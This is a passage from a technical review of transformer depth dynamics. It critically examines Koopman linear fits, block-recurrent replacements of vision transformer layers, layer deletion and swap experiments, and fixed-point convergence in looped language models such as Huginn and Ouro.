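The measured count can be compared with that of a random walk, in which every sublayer adds an independent Gaussian number with mean zero. If each gradient is computed from the two neighboring values, the path's direction turns by an average of $90°/\sqrt{2}$, or about 64°, per sublayer. A path through 64 sublayers has 62 turns, which add up to about 11 rotations. The measured count is thus what one would expect if each sublayer added something unrelated to what came before.

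The shuffled control does not rule this out. Its near-zero count suggests that the shuffling moved each value together with its old gradient, so the gradients no longer corresponded to the direction of motion. If one recomputes the gradients after shuffling, a random sequence also rotates.

The term "periodic orbit" also cannot apply literally. As described in the section on skew products, a state can return to an earlier value without starting a cycle, because the next layer applies a different map. The term would be correct if the weights repeated in a fixed order. The conference abstract omits the claim. Farid surveyed about 200 papers and found no study that tested for limit cycles (isolated periodic orbits) over depth.

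### One linear map for all layers

A more direct approach is to look for a single map that reproduces every layer. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) does this with linear maps. Koopman theory represents a nonlinear system by a linear operator that acts on functions of the state. The simplest practical version fits one matrix $A$ to all layers, so that $Ax_l$ is as close as possible to $x_{l+1}$.

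They fitted one such matrix, of rank 100, for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using 100 prompts per subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the average error was 18% of the length of the next state. The matrix explained none of the variation at the first transition, 35% and 48% at the next two, about 99% in the interior and 73% at the last. Six other models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

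The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because residual layers change the state only a little. Kayal and Dashti compared the fitted matrix with predicting no change on five subjects, and the average error was 0.190 with the matrix and 0.245 with no change. Their formula subtracts the squared error from 1, so even an error of 0.245 counts as 94% explained. The shared matrix removes about 22% of the error left by predicting no change, so it misses most of what the layers do.

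A single map can also reproduce the effect of different layers if the depth can be determined from the state. In the three-layer network of the first section, a state that starts at 1 passes through 0.5, 1.25 and 2.5. These values are all different, so one map could produce the whole sequence. No single map could do so for a state that starts at 4, because the second layer sends 2 to 2 and the third sends 2 to 4. In thousands of dimensions, trajectories almost never pass through the same state at two depths. A good fit along observed trajectories therefore does not show that the layers would act the same way on the same state.

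Kayal and Dashti predict each state from the true previous state, so errors do not accumulate. To replace a stretch of layers, a map must also work when applied to its own output.

### Replacing layers with repeated blocks

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested this with vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. They propose that a trained network's layers fall into a few consecutive groups, each of which can be replaced by its own repeated block. They compared token vectors between layers and set the group boundaries to keep similar layers together. They then trained the repeated blocks to reproduce the original network's states at every layer.

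Their main test used the 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image model. With two blocks, the first replaced layers 1 to 7 and the second replaced layers 8 to 12. With three blocks, the blocks ran seven, three and two times. For each task, they trained a simple readout on top of the frozen network.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth-estimation error (lower is better) |
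|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ViT-B | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Four repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Three repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Two repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Smaller original, ViT-S | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Replacements with two blocks keep 96% of the original accuracy on ImageNet, and those with three keep 98%. They do worse on segmentation and on estimating how far away objects are, where all of them score below the smaller DINOv2 model.

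When Jacobs and colleagues trained three blocks only to predict each layer from the true previous state, ImageNet accuracy was 3.9%. It rose to 72.7% when they also trained the blocks to continue from their own outputs.

However, the repeated blocks are not exactly repeated maps, because a small network inside each block receives the layer number and rescales the attention and MLP corrections and the block's final output. Jacobs and colleagues note that this makes the system non-autonomous. Adding this network raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% at an intermediate stage of development. Other changes to training produced the remaining gain to 83.0%, so the network's effect on the final result could be larger or smaller than 2.5 points.

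Experiments on smaller vision transformers also weaken the inference that layers are similar if a repeated block fits them well. Repeated blocks reproduced the states of untrained networks better than those of trained ones, even though an untrained network's layers have separate random weights and have not been trained toward a common function. Among trained networks, the fit improved with stochastic depth, a training method that randomly skips layers. Skipping plausibly encourages layers to do interchangeable work, because each layer has to function when its neighbors are missing.

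If each group were one repeated map, seven repetitions would reduce the distance to an attractor by a factor of $e$ only if $\kappa$ were at least 0.13, and two repetitions only if it were at least 0.39. Reusing a block saves parameters for any $\kappa$, but attraction within a group requires contraction as well as repetition.

Jacobs and colleagues looked for such attraction in the largest DINOv2 model. Because token vectors grow longer with depth, they studied only the vectors' directions, which approached their final values along S-shaped curves. But similarity to the final direction must reach 1 at the last layer, whether or not there is attraction. Even in a high-dimensional random walk that starts at zero, which has no attractor, the cosine between the state after 90% of the steps and the final state is about 0.95.

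They also added small random disturbances and found that the average path bent back toward the original. Growing vectors can produce this effect without any pull toward the original path. If every later layer adds the same correction to the original and disturbed states, the disturbance keeps its length but becomes smaller relative to the growing vectors, so the angle between the two states shrinks.

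The reported sensitivities leave the question open. For patch tokens, the paper's text states that the final effect shrinks when the disturbance comes at a later layer, but a figure caption states the opposite, that it shrinks when more layers remain after the disturbance. Only the caption's version would mean that the layers reduce disturbances. For the token that summarizes the whole image, later disturbances had a larger effect.

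A linear fit to the averaged directions gave eigenvalues just inside the unit circle and mostly close to 1. If an eigenvalue $1-\kappa$ is close to 1, $\kappa$ is small, so the fit suggests that directions settle slowly compared with the length of a group.

### Deleting and swapping layers

One can also test the original layers without training a replacement. If neighboring layers were identical, swapping them would change nothing. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped adjacent layers in eight language models. Without further training, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity, and cited a similar finding from 2016 for residual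 image networks.

Tolerance of swaps is limited evidence that layers are similar, because dissimilar layers can tolerate them too. If one layer adds the vector $a$ to every state and another adds $b$, the result is $x + a + b$ in either order, even if $a$ and $b$ have nothing in common. In the moving-target example, swapping two neighboring layers changes the output by only $\kappa^2 v$, which for $\kappa = 0.1$ is 1% of the distance between their targets, however large that distance is. In general, the order of two residual layers matters only to the extent that one layer's correction changes the other's. This effect is small when both corrections are small and smooth.

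Deletion instead tests how well a network tolerates losing a layer's correction. Once the state in the example follows its target with a constant gap, deleting a layer shifts the state by $v$, and each later layer shrinks that shift by a factor of $1-\kappa$. A network can therefore tolerate a deletion because later layers shrink the resulting shift, because the missing correction was small, or because it mattered little to the prediction.

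Swapping layers can still reveal differences between them. Jacobs and colleagues found that DINOv2 stayed accurate when they swapped layers within a group, but failed when they replaced a layer with one from another group. This is probably the best evidence that the groups are meaningful, because it comes from the original layers rather than a trained imitation. However, layers in different groups are usually further apart, so the result could reflect distance in depth rather than differences in function. Comparing equally distant pairs of layers within a group and across a group boundary would separate the two explanations.

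Results from models that do repeat a block point to the same limitation. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that looped models were less robust to swaps than an ordinary baseline, which repeats no blocks. Swapping two-layer blocks hurt the fully looped model much more on two tasks than it hurt the baseline or a partially looped model. A repeated block usually contains several different layers, so repeating it exactly does not make neighboring layers interchangeable.

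In the same work, running four consecutive layers from the middle of a network a second time, without further training, improved performance on some simple reasoning tasks. These layers can evidently use their own output, as the map in an autonomous system must at every step. One extra pass does not show whether the state would settle after many passes.

### Transformers that do repeat a block

Looped transformers, by comparison, repeat their maps exactly. The simplest design uses one block at every step, and *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) applies it to images. Looped language models usually repeat a group of layers, often with separate layers before and after it. In the moving-target example, sharing the weights sets $v$ to zero, so only the rate of contraction matters. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives the corresponding bound, in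 which the distance to a fixed point shrinks by a constant factor per pass. The bound holds only if the block contracts near that point, which training does not guarantee.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured convergence in four looped models on 256 mathematics problems. It compared the state after each layer in every pass with the state after the same layer in pass 128. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops, but kept drifting in Ouro.

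In the three models that settled, each layer of the block approached its own fixed state, so the state moved through the same sequence in every pass. The three-layer network that repeats its layers and approaches the cycle 4, 2, 2 behaves the same way. The term "periodic orbit" is literally correct if each layer counts as a step, because the maps recur in a fixed order, but the same behavior is convergence to a fixed point if each step is a whole pass.

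Other looped models have shown orbits, slow drifts and oscillations across passes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) collects these reports and notes that models with the same architecture, training objective and performance can settle into different kinds of motion. It is unclear whether this motion helps the computation or is only a disturbance that dies out slowly. Blayney and colleagues found that such behavior was rare in their data, where the vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point.

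More recent measurements show that tokens can settle at very different times. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, counted a token in Huginn as settled once its vector changed by less than 2% in every later pass they observed. The number of passes needed was only weakly related to the token's position (rank correlation 0.14), and some tokens settled before others that came earlier in the text.

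They also prove a result like the moving-target example with drift that fades to zero. With causal attention, the earlier tokens act as a driver for the current one. If the earlier tokens' states converge and the current token's update contracts at a fixed rate, the current token converges to the fixed point determined by those final states, the same limit it would reach if it used them from the beginning.

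This suggests a practical test of convergence. During each pass, attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens. The test is to replace the vectors from every pass with those from the final pass. In Huginn, this barely changes accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, but in Ouro, run for four passes, accuracy collapses.

Training also affects whether a looped model settles. Huang and colleagues trained models with a fixed depth of five passes. When the gradient ran through all five, extending the model to 64 passes raised perplexity by more than 25%, and replacing the stored vectors raised it by 21%. When the gradient ran through only the last two passes, the increases were at most 2% and 3%.

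Standard transformers also train at one fixed depth with gradients through every layer. Looped models trained this way failed to reach fixed points, even though every step applied the same map. It would be surprising if unshared layers settled under the same training, although results for looped models cannot establish that they don't.

Looped models that converge also use input injection, which standard stacks lack. It supplies the original input again at every pass. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama use it, but Ouro does not. Blayney and colleagues isolated the effect of injection in untrained 12-layer models. Most types of normalization led to stable fixed points with injection, but none did without it.

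Part of the reason is visible in the linear part of the update,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u + \text{nonlinear terms},$$

where $x_t$ is the state after $t$ passes and $u$ the injected input. Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, so the linear part keeps the old state in full. In the converted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has size 0.48, so the linear part eventually about halves what remains of the old state at each pass. An ordinary residual layer has the identity in place of $A$.

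The untrained models also show how an apparent attractor can arise. With the pre-norm design and no injection, the state's length grew without limit while its direction seemed to converge, because each new correction was small compared with the accumulated state. The same effect could explain some of the directional convergence in DINOv2. The result is also a problem for the moving-target picture, because a pre-norm layer applied repeatedly may have no fixed point for the state to follow.

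Blayney and colleagues found another reason not to equate layers with passes. They measured how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens at each layer. In Ouro, each pass through the block produced a pattern similar to that of an entire ordinary model from the Llama family. By this measure, an ordinary stack corresponds to a single pass through the loop, while the convergence in looped models occurs over many passes. Huginn, however, resembled no known ordinary model, and the converted Llama repeats only the middle part of the original pattern.
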